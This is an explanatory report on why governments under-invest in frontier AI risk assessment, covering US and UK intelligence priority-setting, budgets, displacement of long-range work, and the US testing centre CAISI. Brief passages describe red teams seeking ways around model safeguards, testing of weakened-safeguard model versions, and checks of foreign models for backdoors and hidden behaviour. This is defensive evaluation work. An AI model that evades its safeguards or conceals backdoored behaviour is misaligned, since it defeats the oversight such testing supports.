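# How governments prioritise frontier AI risk assessment against competing urgent demands

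## How governments decide which threats to study

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a group led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge uses a wider definition, which includes leading specialised models and the software agents and robots that developers build on them. This definition sets no threshold for size or computing power.

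Frontier AI risk assessment is government work to find out what harm the most advanced AI systems could do. Part of this work is testing, in which engineers give a model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, under controlled conditions, and "red teams" look for ways around its safeguards. The US Commerce Department does this at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. The United Kingdom does it at the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Intelligence agencies look for what developers and users do not disclose, such as how close a foreign laboratory is to some capability, or what criminals are doing with the models they have. Threat analysts then combine test results and intelligence to judge what is likely to happen.

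Assessing frontier AI risk requires people who are also needed for work on wars, terrorism and cyberattacks. Governments choose between these demands when they rank topics for the intelligence agencies, when they set budgets, and when managers assign work each day. Different people make these decisions at different times, so a topic can rank high and still receive little money or staff time. People disagree about whether this happens because of bureaucratic habit, missing information or deliberate choice.

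### Ranking the topics

The United States ranks its intelligence priorities through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. President George W. Bush signed the directive behind it on 24 February 2003. According to the NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an article for staff of the signals-intelligence agency, the framework contains a matrix that links each intelligence issue to particular places or organisations.

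The current rules for setting American intelligence priorities are in Intelligence Community Directive 204, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. John Ratcliffe signed it in January 2021 as Director of National Intelligence, whose office coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads first submit what they want to know. For each topic, a senior official called an Intelligence Topic Expert decides between the proposals and recommends a priority to the Director. The President and the National Security Advisor choose the top tier. After that, only the Director can change a priority, on instructions from the White House, after a routine review, or ad hoc when a new issue emerges. Frontier AI can therefore move up the list quickly. Officials who propose raising a priority may also propose "areas for de-emphasis".

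It is less clear how a high rank affects the resources a topic receives. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* describes the framework as perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence, and says officials use it to allocate resources. The directive, however, requires only that priorities "inform" the allocation of resources and the budget, and no tier comes with a fixed number of posts or dollars.

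British ministers set their priorities in the National Security Council, which the Prime Minister chairs. The Joint Intelligence Committee sits below the Council, and its senior officials review and endorse assessments. The Committee has also been formally responsible for giving early warning and helping to write the statements of what the agencies should collect. The Cabinet Office's 2011 review, *Supporting the National Security Council*, recommended that the Council's priorities be the main influence on the Committee's agenda.

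The Independent Surveillance Review gives the fullest public account of how this became instructions for the foreign intelligence service (SIS, or MI6) and the signals-intelligence agency (GCHQ). Departments submitted statements of demand, which officials turned into detailed questions tied to policy aims, with a three-year outlook and an annual review. For unforeseen events such as the Arab Spring or the rise of Islamic State, the Committee's chairman could order a "Temporary Intelligence Watch" mid-year. The procedure has probably changed since, because parliamentary overseers now refer to a 2023 "Intelligence Outcomes Prioritisation" process.

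Both countries start their lists from what departments ask for, and both lists cover only intelligence. CAISI and AISI belong to civilian departments, so even ranking frontier AI in the top tier would not by itself give either of them another tester.

### Setting the budget

Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation law permits a programme or a level of spending, and a separate appropriation law provides the money. Congress can therefore authorise a body and then appropriate less than the authorised sum, or nothing. If it has not passed the appropriation when the fiscal year starts on 1 October, a stopgap law usually continues the old spending levels and generally bars new programmes, which makes it hard to start work on a new subject. CAISI's budget is part of the Commerce Department's and goes through this procedure.

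In Britain, the Treasury fixes each department's total budget for several years at a time in spending reviews. This gives some protection to work that is already funded, but work on a threat that emerges just after a review has to wait for the next one or use money taken from something else. AISI's budget comes from this system, as does the Single Intelligence Account, which funds MI5, SIS and GCHQ. The account's budget rose from £4.49 billion in 2022/23 to £4.90 billion in 2023/24, according to the *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies.

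A small example in that report shows that giving AI high priority did not guarantee secure funding. In 2023 Britain was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit, and the Prime Minister was clearly interested in the subject. An SIS science programme was giving expertise and research money to the government's AI Taskforce, both for work on advanced models and to speed up the use of AI in national security. Reviewers in December 2023 praised the programme as well led but rated it amber instead of green because the spending review had left its finances uncertain, which does not show that its funding was cut.

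Hiring rules can also keep a government from acting on its priorities. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), the Cabinet Office body that writes most of the Committee's assessments, aimed to recruit 61 people in 2022/23 but recruited only 13 because of a Cabinet Office recruitment freeze. The JIO's staff fell from 106 to just under 98 in a year when, by its own account, Russia and Ukraine dominated its work.

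### Handing out the day's work

Analysts write both current intelligence and strategic analysis. Current intelligence reports the day's events to officials who must act soon. For example, a paragraph in the morning summary might report that a criminal group had used a newly released AI model to break into a hospital network. Strategic analysis examines at greater length where a threat is heading, with no deadline set by events. It produces conclusions such as the British agencies' published judgement that highly capable states will most likely be able to use AI to create more advanced cyberattacks.

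The same small staff often does both long-range and urgent work. According to the College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community 2025* (2025), the Joint Intelligence Organisation produces a daily intelligence summary for ministers, short rapid assessments, and fuller assessments for the Joint Intelligence Committee. In 2023/24 it issued 47 Committee assessments and 188 shorter papers. These figures only roughly indicate the balance between the two kinds of work, since a full assessment may concern a war already under way.

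In a crisis, managers move staff to urgent work. The Intelligence and Security Committee reports that analysts from other JIO teams supported the Middle East and Ukraine teams at points of crisis in 2023/24. In the previous year, most of one unit in the National Security Secretariat, which serves the National Security Council, worked on Ukraine at one stage. Such moves can cause displacement, the loss of staff time or money from long-range work to urgent work. But the only loss the JIO reported was to corporate and organisational development. It did not name the teams that lent analysts, and nothing published shows that work on AI suffered.

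If the Director of National Intelligence moved frontier AI into a high priority tier next month, agencies would label their requirements and analysis programmes with the corresponding code. But the year's money would already be allocated, largely to salaries, satellites, computers and buildings that serve many topics at once. A manager could reassign two analysts to frontier AI, but could lose them again as soon as the White House wanted an urgent paper on another subject.

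### What outsiders can see

Neither the United States nor Britain publishes intelligence spending by topic. The United States discloses only the total for its National Intelligence Program. Britain discloses the total for its Single Intelligence Account but withholds each agency's share, arguing that adversaries could use it to work out the scale and focus of the agencies' work. Some headcounts are public. GCHQ had about 7,550 staff in March 2024, MI5 about 5,660 and SIS about 3,930. MI5 also publishes a breakdown of its operational effort, with 57% going to counter-terrorism, 27% to state threats and 16% to terrorism related to Northern Ireland. AI is not a separate category, so any MI5 work on it is counted under those three.

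According to a published passage about GCHQ, the 2023 prioritisation moved effort towards two subjects and required less work on a third, with part of a workforce redeployed. The government removed the names of all three subjects and the number of people involved, so readers cannot tell which subject was cut back.

Outsiders have to rely on open budgets, organisation charts, published assessments, testimony and, after a disaster, public inquiries. These sources reveal more about civilian bodies than about intelligence agencies. Researchers can follow an AI testing centre from year to year, but they may be unable to tell an intelligence agency with fifty people working on frontier AI from one with none. Official oversight is also incomplete. The Intelligence and Security Committee complains that security work has spread to policy department teams that its remit does not cover.

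### Too little compared with what?

A claim of underinvestment needs a yardstick, and all of the available ones are poor.

Critics usually compare one threat with another. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a think-tank memo to the incoming Trump administration, objects that most American collection and analysis still goes to traditional threats. It calls for some technology topics to enter the top two tiers of the framework, and for regular "net assessments" comparing American and foreign capabilities. The memo gives no figures for the present split, and it focuses more on economic and technological competition with China than on harm from AI itself. A deeper problem with such comparisons is that some threats take more resources to study than others. Watching one terrorist suspect can take shifts of surveillance officers, whereas a few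 engineers with enough computing power can learn a good deal about a model. It is also unknown whether the share going to terrorism is the right benchmark.

Judging an agency's capacity against its own mandate can give a misleading picture of which threats it neglects. If officials understand the mandate too narrowly, they can miss serious gaps. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee judged the resources for countering China's "whole-of-state" approach "completely inadequate". It also found that the agencies had until recently not recognised any responsibility for countering Chinese interference in the United Kingdom, so they would have had little shortfall to report against their duty as they then understood it. A broad mandate, by contrast, can make almost any topic look neglected. The Joint Intelligence Organisation had 116 staff in March 2024, and its subjects include geopolitics,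 emerging technology, health security, climate change and horizon scanning.

An economist would judge the allocation by the value of one more analyst. Too little goes to frontier AI if moving an analyst there from another subject would prevent more harm than it allowed. This test is hard to apply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an extra AI analyst has a one in 1,000 chance of changing a decision and so averting a £10 billion loss, which gives an expected benefit of £10 million. An extra terrorism analyst with a one in ten chance of averting a £50 million loss is worth £5 million, so the move is worthwhile. If the first chance is really one in 5,000, the benefit drops to £2 million and the move is a mistake. Nobody has a record of past frontier AI disasters that would show which estimate is closer. The value of the first recruit may also be a poor guide to the value of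 a team, because an analyst without clearances, computing power or contacts in the laboratories achieves little, while a team of ten with all of them may achieve far more than ten times as much.

### The 2026 comparison of 24 countries

Another approach is to compare governments, as the World Internet Conference group did for 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators in six areas and gave each country a tier from S (best) to D on every indicator. They assigned tiers by checking set conditions rather than adding up points, and they published no overall score or ranking. They count tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The percentages below are the share of all assessments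 in an area that reached those tiers.

| Area | Share in tiers S and A | Weakest indicator (countries in S or A) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Governance structure, resources and implementation (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border information sharing and exercises (7) |
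| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident and near-miss reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

About 40% of countries reached the upper tiers on emergency response, which is one indicator in the monitoring area. The area's average is higher because 16 of the 24 countries reached those tiers on spotting and tracking risks, a requirement that an agency can largely meet by publishing warnings and situation reports.

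The group argues that testing is weaker because safety research and red teaming depend more directly on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. This is plausible and consistent with the scoring rules. A country reaches tier A on standards, one of the most widely met indicators, if it has published a national AI standard (an international standard adopted unchanged counts), participates in the relevant international committee and has one supporting arrangement, such as a work plan. Tier A on red teaming requires someone to employ testers, because it depends on published results from tests of whole systems or agents, together with either red-team results or both official guidance and a procedure for testing before release.

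Secrecy also explains an unknown part of the gap. Exercises and incident responses count only if researchers can find a record of them, and governments publish laws more readily than the results of classified tests. The group concedes that finding no evidence of an activity does not prove it never happened, and it excluded military uses.

The comparison is a weaker guide to funding than it appears. The indicator that mentions resources also covers how governments manage their own use of AI. A country can reach tier A on it without a dedicated budget if it has a permanent governance body, binding rules for officials who use AI and a training course for civil servants. Seven countries reached the upper tiers, but that does not show that they spend enough on risk assessment.

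## Competing explanations for the neglect of emerging threats

Suppose a government employs three people to study frontier AI and its critics think it needs thirty. The small team may reflect a considered choice, in which leaders know of the threat but decide that the money would do more good elsewhere, such as in counter-terrorism. It may instead reflect an information gap, in which the responsible agency lacks facts about the threat or cannot interpret them. A third possibility is bureaucratic, in which the agency knows enough to act but neglects the threat because of its routines, incentives, division of duties or hiring rules.

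A remedy for one cause of neglect may do nothing about another. A law that makes companies share their test results will not help an agency that has nobody free to read them. Hiring ten more people will not help if leaders think the risk is imaginary and assign the new staff to another subject.

### Urgent work and planning

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon proposed a "Gresham's law" of planning, named after the rule that bad money drives good money out of circulation. People who have both routine and open-ended tasks tend to do the routine ones first, even when they are not especially short of time. A routine task comes with a procedure, and usually with someone waiting for the result, whereas nobody notices if a study of next year's AI models makes no progress on a given day. In a later essay, excerpted in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational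 Planning*, Simon wrote that crises, as well as everyday activities, drive out planning.

In 1976 the U.S. Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the American intelligence agencies, reported a similar problem at the CIA and called it the "current events" syndrome. Policymakers kept asking for more coverage of the day's news, and in-depth work on long-range problems lost resources as analysts tried to keep up. Almost thirty years later the WMD Commission, which examined American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, cited the Church Committee's report and complained that many of the same obstacles to good analysis kept recurring. The commission's complaint was broader and included poor technical expertise and analysts who did not state their assumptions.

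Bureaucratic habit could explain why governments continue to neglect emerging threats. A simpler possible explanation is that presidents and ministers want daily reporting and keep asking for it, knowing roughly how much other work it displaces.

### An example of displacement

The damage that urgent work does to long-range work depends on how busy a team already is. The following example uses invented numbers and a standard model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

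One team does one task at a time. It always takes urgent tasks first but finishes any task it has already started. Tasks arrive at random, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short tasks and a few very long ones. The average length, S, is one week here. Urgent tasks fill a share u of the team's time and long-range tasks fill another 20%, so the total load is ρ = u + 0.2.

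A new urgent task waits for the team to finish the task in hand, which takes ρS on average, and then for any urgent tasks already in the queue. Its average wait is ρS/(1−u). A new long-range task waits for everything that is already in the queue, and also for every urgent task that arrives while it is waiting. This makes its average wait

ρS / ((1 − u)(1 − ρ)).

If urgent work takes 60% of the team's time, the total load is 80% and the wait for long-range work is 0.8/(0.4 × 0.2), or 10 weeks. If urgent work rises to 75%, the total load is 95% and the wait is 0.95/(0.25 × 0.05), or 76 weeks.

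| Time on urgent tasks | Total load | Average wait, urgent task | Average wait, long-range task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 70% | 90% | 3 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 75% | 95% | 3.8 weeks | 76 weeks |

The top and bottom rows differ by only about eight urgent tasks a year, 31 against 39. A minister who asks for urgent papers gets them less than two weeks later than before and may not notice a problem. Someone who counts hours would not notice either, because in all three rows the team spends 20% of its time on long-range tasks and finishes about ten of them a year. The long-range papers come out later because the team has used up its slack. Once urgent work takes more than 80% of its time, the team starts to lose long-range hours, which is displacement in the strict sense, and the backlog grows without limit.

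The model leaves out most of what a good manager would do, such as refusing requests, borrowing staff or giving two people a deadline and protecting them from interruptions. It also assumes that long-range tasks are no longer than urgent ones, and that every analyst can do both. The waits are long-run averages, so a team that was overloaded for two months would not build up a 76-week delay. On the other hand, real analysts often drop a half-finished study when a crisis breaks, and a study of an AI model may be worthless by the time it appears. The example shows that a small rise in urgent work can cause long delays without anyone deciding that long-range work matters less, but it does not establish how large the effect is in any real agency.

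### Little credit for prevention

Elected leaders set agencies' budgets, and voters may give them little credit for preventing harm. The best-known evidence comes from US natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares votes in more than 3,000 counties at five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending and estimates of the damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning.

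Their main regression has this form:

V = β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V₀ + county effect + year effect + error

V is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party, and V₀ is the same figure at the previous election. D, R and P are damage, relief spending and preparedness spending in the three years before the election, each measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The county effect controls for fixed traits of a county, such as being on a hurricane coast, and the year effect controls for national conditions, such as economic growth. The estimates therefore depend on whether the president's party did unusually well in a county after unusually high spending there.

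In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient on relief spending (β₂) was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. The coefficient on preparedness spending (β₃) was statistically indistinguishable from zero, at −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104.

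The government's spending was consistent with these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over its useful life. These are averages for the projects the government funded. Further projects might prevent less damage per dollar, and they do not claim to know the best split between relief and preparedness.

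Impatience does not seem to explain why voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Relief in the last year before an election won about as much support as relief spread over three years, and voters gave no credit for preparedness even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it was collective, such as clearing debris. If this is right, frontier AI risk assessment is unlikely to win votes, because it does not give money directly to individuals.

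But voting records cannot show whether people dislike prevention or have not heard about it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents then rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

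People may judge a hypothetical governor more generously than a real one, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures on disaster preparedness to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures over a similar period. The sample is small, and politicians sometimes scheduled these votes just after a disaster.

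The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the survey told people what the governor had spent, whereas few voters in an ordinary election know how much went on flood planning in their county. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a separate study that attributes opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information, not to a lack of experience with disasters. Politicians may be misinformed as well. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically think that the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. If so, what looks like a bad incentive is partly a misunderstanding of what voters want. Short argues in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster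 Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending has bipartisan support, is not wasteful, and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid.

Better-informed voters might not solve the problem, though. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters do not know politicians' motives. Fully rational voters in this model can be certain that their leaders spend too little on prevention and still re-elect them at very high rates. They may even punish a leader who spends more. This can happen because a voter who sees a new levee contract cannot tell whether the politician wanted the levee or wanted to reward the contractor.

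In Good Authority, Malhotra has since used the 2009 result to help explain why the United States was poorly equipped for a pandemic. The result is harder to extend to AI. Voters know what a flood does and can see a levee, but much of the government's work on frontier AI is secret or highly technical. This gives voters even less chance to reward the work, but it also makes the work unlike anything the disaster studies tested. Elections also do not explain what career officials do, since a manager who assigns analysts does not run for office. The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that leaders get little credit for prevention when voters cannot see it.

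### Attention comes in bursts

Leaders can deal with only a few subjects at a time, however much their agencies know. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments therefore respond disproportionately to problems. Warnings pile up with little effect until something forces the subject onto the agenda, and then policy changes a great deal at once. Jones and Baumgartner found evidence of this in the American federal budget. Yearly percentage changes in budget categories include more tiny changes, more huge ones and fewer in between than the roughly bell-shaped distribution that would result if governments adjusted spending smoothly as information came in.

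A budget can also jump for good reasons, such as the start of a war, so the shape of the curve does not prove that anyone ignored a warning. Flood control provides clearer evidence. Healy and Malhotra found that damage from disasters in general had no detectable effect on later preparedness spending, but after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood controls. Katrina did not change the danger of flooding in California's Central Valley, which experts had called a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, before the hurricane. Yet Californians approved a $4.1 billion flood-control bond in 2006, with 64% in favour, after supporters cited Katrina on the ballot.

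Interest in a threat can fade before the work to address it is complete. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The comparison exaggerates the drop because the first poll counted two priorities per person and the second only one. Residents may also have worried less because repairs were under way. The city's experience after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 is stronger evidence. The hurricane led to a federal programme of flood defences due for completion in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the defences were still unfinished when Katrina struck.

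Under this pattern, a testing centre would have nearly flat budgets for years and then more money than it could spend well. Its managers would therefore have reason to prepare a plan before the money arrived.

### Threats without an owner

Governments may neglect a new threat because no single department is responsible for it. Frontier AI concerns a commerce department that deals with the companies, intelligence agencies that watch foreign laboratories, a health department that works on biological weapons, and the police. Each can reasonably assume that another is handling it. Until recently, no British department was clearly responsible for dealing with Chinese interference either.

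An agency given the job of assessing frontier AI risk may still neglect it. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies put less energy and fewer resources into tasks outside their dominant culture, meaning their shared idea of what their real work is. For example, an intelligence agency whose main work is recruiting human sources might treat a small unit of machine-learning engineers as a support service. The engineers would then find it hard to get promoted, and the best would leave.

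An agency that wants to assess frontier AI risk may still struggle to hire the people it needs. AI companies can usually pay engineers much more than a government can, and security clearances often take months. General rules, such as the recruitment freeze at Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, add to the difficulty without reflecting a judgement about any particular threat. However, hiring trouble can also be an excuse. If leaders exempt another kind of specialist from the pay rules but not AI engineers, their priorities are part of the explanation.

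### What officials may not know

The explanations so far assume that someone in government knows enough to act, but often the relevant facts are inside a company. Developers know how they trained a model, what their own tests found, and how often it has misbehaved in internal use. A government can get these facts through voluntary agreements, disclosure laws, or its own tests, though it may need spies to get them from a foreign company.

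An agency can have the facts about a threat without understanding them. If a company reports that its new model broke into a simulated network in three attempts out of ten, whether this is alarming depends on whether the network resembled a real hospital's, whether each attempt cost $50 or $50,000, and whether a competent criminal could have done it anyway. An agency with no specialists cannot answer these questions, and its officials may file the report with a dozen others that sound equally worrying. More disclosure would make their problem worse, because they need people who can interpret the reports they already have.

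Other facts are not available to anyone, such as how a model that does not exist yet will behave or how terrorists will use it. Research can narrow the uncertainty, but some will remain when leaders have to decide, so a government that says it is waiting for certainty is choosing how to act without it.

Historians of surprise attacks have argued for decades about whether better information would have helped. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) found that American officials had plenty of signs of what Japan was planning in 1941, but these were buried among irrelevant and misleading reports, which she called noise. It became obvious which reports mattered only after the attack. Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes in the best-known failures were most often made by the leaders who received the intelligence, rather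 than by the people who collected or analysed it.

If Wohlstetter's account fits AI, a government should hire analysts who can tell important test results from trivial ones, but if Betts's does, ministers will not act even on good analysis. Both accounts can hold in the same case, because an ambiguous warning is easy to dismiss. Betts also pointed out that an agency that warns more readily will raise more false alarms, and that leaders then learn to discount its warnings. AI analysts face this problem too, because if a capability arrives two years later than they predicted, their warning may look like a mistake in the meantime.

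### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Researchers can rarely test whether information by itself changes what leaders do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that tested this with the help of Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, whose members include thousands of local governments.

One experiment examined the beliefs of 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, who estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own towns. Each official could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for the results of a real study. On average they offered tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, and further when the study had a large sample. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

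The other experiment measured effects on policy. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors due to attend a convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute talk. The speaker presented evidence that reminder letters increase tax payment, and the mayors took away a short printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the team asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were sending them. Attending the talk raised the probability by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

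Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. If the invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, adoption rose by about four percentage points across all invited mayors. That figure is a better guide to what a government would gain by offering briefings to busy leaders. Mayors who could not run again were as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as those who could, so hopes of re-election do not seem to have driven the result.

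The talk may instead have worked by reminding mayors that tax collection mattered, although Hjort and colleagues found no rise in another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying. A recommendation from a body the mayors trusted might have worked just as well without any evidence. The letters were also cheap, simple and easy for a mayor to order, and several randomised trials had already shown that they worked. Frontier AI risk assessment costs more, needs scarce staff and requires several institutions to agree, and nobody can test in a trial whether it averts disasters. The experiment does rule out the view that leaders never act on evidence unless a crisis forces them to. A fair test for AI would brief randomly chosen officials on a model's dangers and then count the posts they fund.

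Studies of officials and AI have measured steps that come before funding decisions. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 and found that many felt poorly informed about decisions involving AI. This is consistent with the explanation that governments lack information, although local officials do not set intelligence budgets. In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Messages with expert information and messages with a story each led more legislators to engage with the material than a neutral message did. Opening a link does not show that a legislator would fund a laboratory, but the result suggests that legislators had some untapped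 interest.

### Choosing other priorities

Low investment may also be deliberate. A minister who moves ten analysts from terrorism to frontier AI risks the safety of people whom terrorists are trying to kill now, in return for a benefit that is a guess about future systems. A reasonable person can see the same warnings as a worried AI researcher and still leave the analysts where they are.

Doubt about the size of the risk strengthens this case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did, and that people will have time to adapt and keep control. A leader who agrees might prefer to spend money on securing hospital computer networks, which would also protect against human hackers. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research that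 reduces uncertainty about AI. Doubt is a better argument against expensive restrictions than against further research, which is a waste only if no plausible finding would change what the government does.

Waiting can also be sensible. Models change quickly, so a test designed this year may be of little use for systems released two years from now. Companies already test their models at their own expense, and a finance ministry might think that public money will buy better methods later. But a government cannot gain experience quickly. If engineers need two years to get clearances, build tools and win the trust of the laboratories, a government that waits for clear evidence of a threat before starting will not be ready to assess it until two years after that evidence appears.

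The fear of losing a race with China is a different kind of reason for neglect, because it applies even if the risks are real. If the first country to build much more capable AI gains a lasting military advantage, a few months' delay might do more harm than testing would prevent. Testing can cause such delays because it takes up company engineers' time and a bad result creates pressure to hold back a model. It also creates sensitive records that a foreign intelligence service could steal. Vice President JD Vance expressed a version of this view at a summit in Paris in February 2025, when he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

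The argument about racing China works better against restrictions on AI than against assessment of it. Competent testers can clear a safe model faster than nervous officials who have no evidence. The government also needs people with the same skills to judge how capable Chinese models are, which matters to anyone who wants to win the race. Someone who fully accepts the argument could therefore want the government to hire more analysts even if it regulates less.

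Governments can easily claim after the fact that they deliberately gave a threat low priority. This explanation is convincing when records, preferably made before anything went wrong, show that leaders received the warning, compared the options and accepted the risk. A small budget is not enough evidence, because the budget would also be small if nobody had ever raised the subject. A speech is not enough either, since a leader can praise rapid AI development in public while officials quietly expand a testing team.

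### How the causes combine

In their article *Blindsided?* (2002), Charles Parker and Eric Stern examined why the attacks of September 2001 surprised the American government. They looked at how leaders think, how agencies are organised, and how issues compete for a place on the political agenda. They treated these as parts of one explanation, since an overconfident leader, a divided bureaucracy and a crowded agenda can each make the others worse.

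Suppose a recruitment freeze leaves a government's frontier AI agency without engineers. A company then sends the agency worrying test results that nobody there can interpret. The agency's next briefing describes the risk as speculative, so the minister reasonably spends the money on something else. An investigator would hear about a deliberate decision from the minister and about missing evidence from the analysts. Both accounts would be honest, even though the neglect began with the freeze.

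Ignorance can be a result of underinvestment as well as a cause of it. A government that does not test models will have little evidence that they are dangerous, and it may then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to test them. An argument that neglect came from an information gap therefore has to show not only that officials did not know about a threat, but also that they could not have found out with the staff and powers they had, or that they had no reason to look.

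The order of events can help separate the causes of neglect, as can changes that affect only one cause. Such changes are rare because a crisis usually brings information, attention and money together, so the table starts with information that arrives without a crisis. Each entry describes one explanation on its own, but where two causes both contribute, removing one may have no effect until the other is removed too.

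| Change or comparison | If the bureaucratic explanation is right | If there is an information gap | If leaders made a considered choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear information arrives without a crisis | Officials circulate it, but staffing and budgets hardly move | Leaders move people and money to the threat at the next opportunity | Nothing changes unless the information undermines the leaders' reasons |
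| Urgent work eases | Long-range AI work recovers if urgent tasks had displaced it, but not if the threat has no owner or the agency cannot hire | Little changes, because officials still do not know what they are missing | Leaders give the free staff to subjects they rank higher |
| Money for AI risk assessment arrives | Posts stay empty or the money drifts to established work, unless money was the only obstacle | Testing produces new facts, and alarming ones lead to requests for more | Leaders who did not want the money spend it slowly, redirect it or try to cancel it |
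| Two governments know the same things | Their investment differs with their workload, hiring rules and division of duties | They invest similar amounts for their size | Their investment differs with their aims, such as winning a race with China |

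## The American AI testing centre

CAISI is a good first test of these explanations because Congress funds it openly and journalists have followed its troubles closely. Two administrations have added to its work since 2023, while Congress has kept CAISI's annual appropriation at $10 million.

### A growing list of duties

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it, although no law required them to. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, removed "Safety" from its name and directed it towards national security risks and foreign AI. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis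 from safety to standards and innovation.

A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI more tasks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, sorts the duties in the plan and in Lutnick's announcement into four groups. CAISI is supposed to bring AI experts into government, develop tests and standards, monitor AI progress by running those tests, and share its findings while representing the United States in international standards bodies. The plan only recommends these tasks, so CAISI can legally leave some of them undone.

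Some of CAISI's duties have little to do with risk. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff test AI systems for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and check foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. They also track international competition in AI and oppose foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. CAISI therefore spends only part of its budget on frontier AI risk assessment.

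In May 2026 NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let government testers examine models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some on unreleased models. This number is hard to interpret because an evaluation could be a day of standard tests or weeks of attempts to break a model's safeguards. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI has revealed little about its methods.

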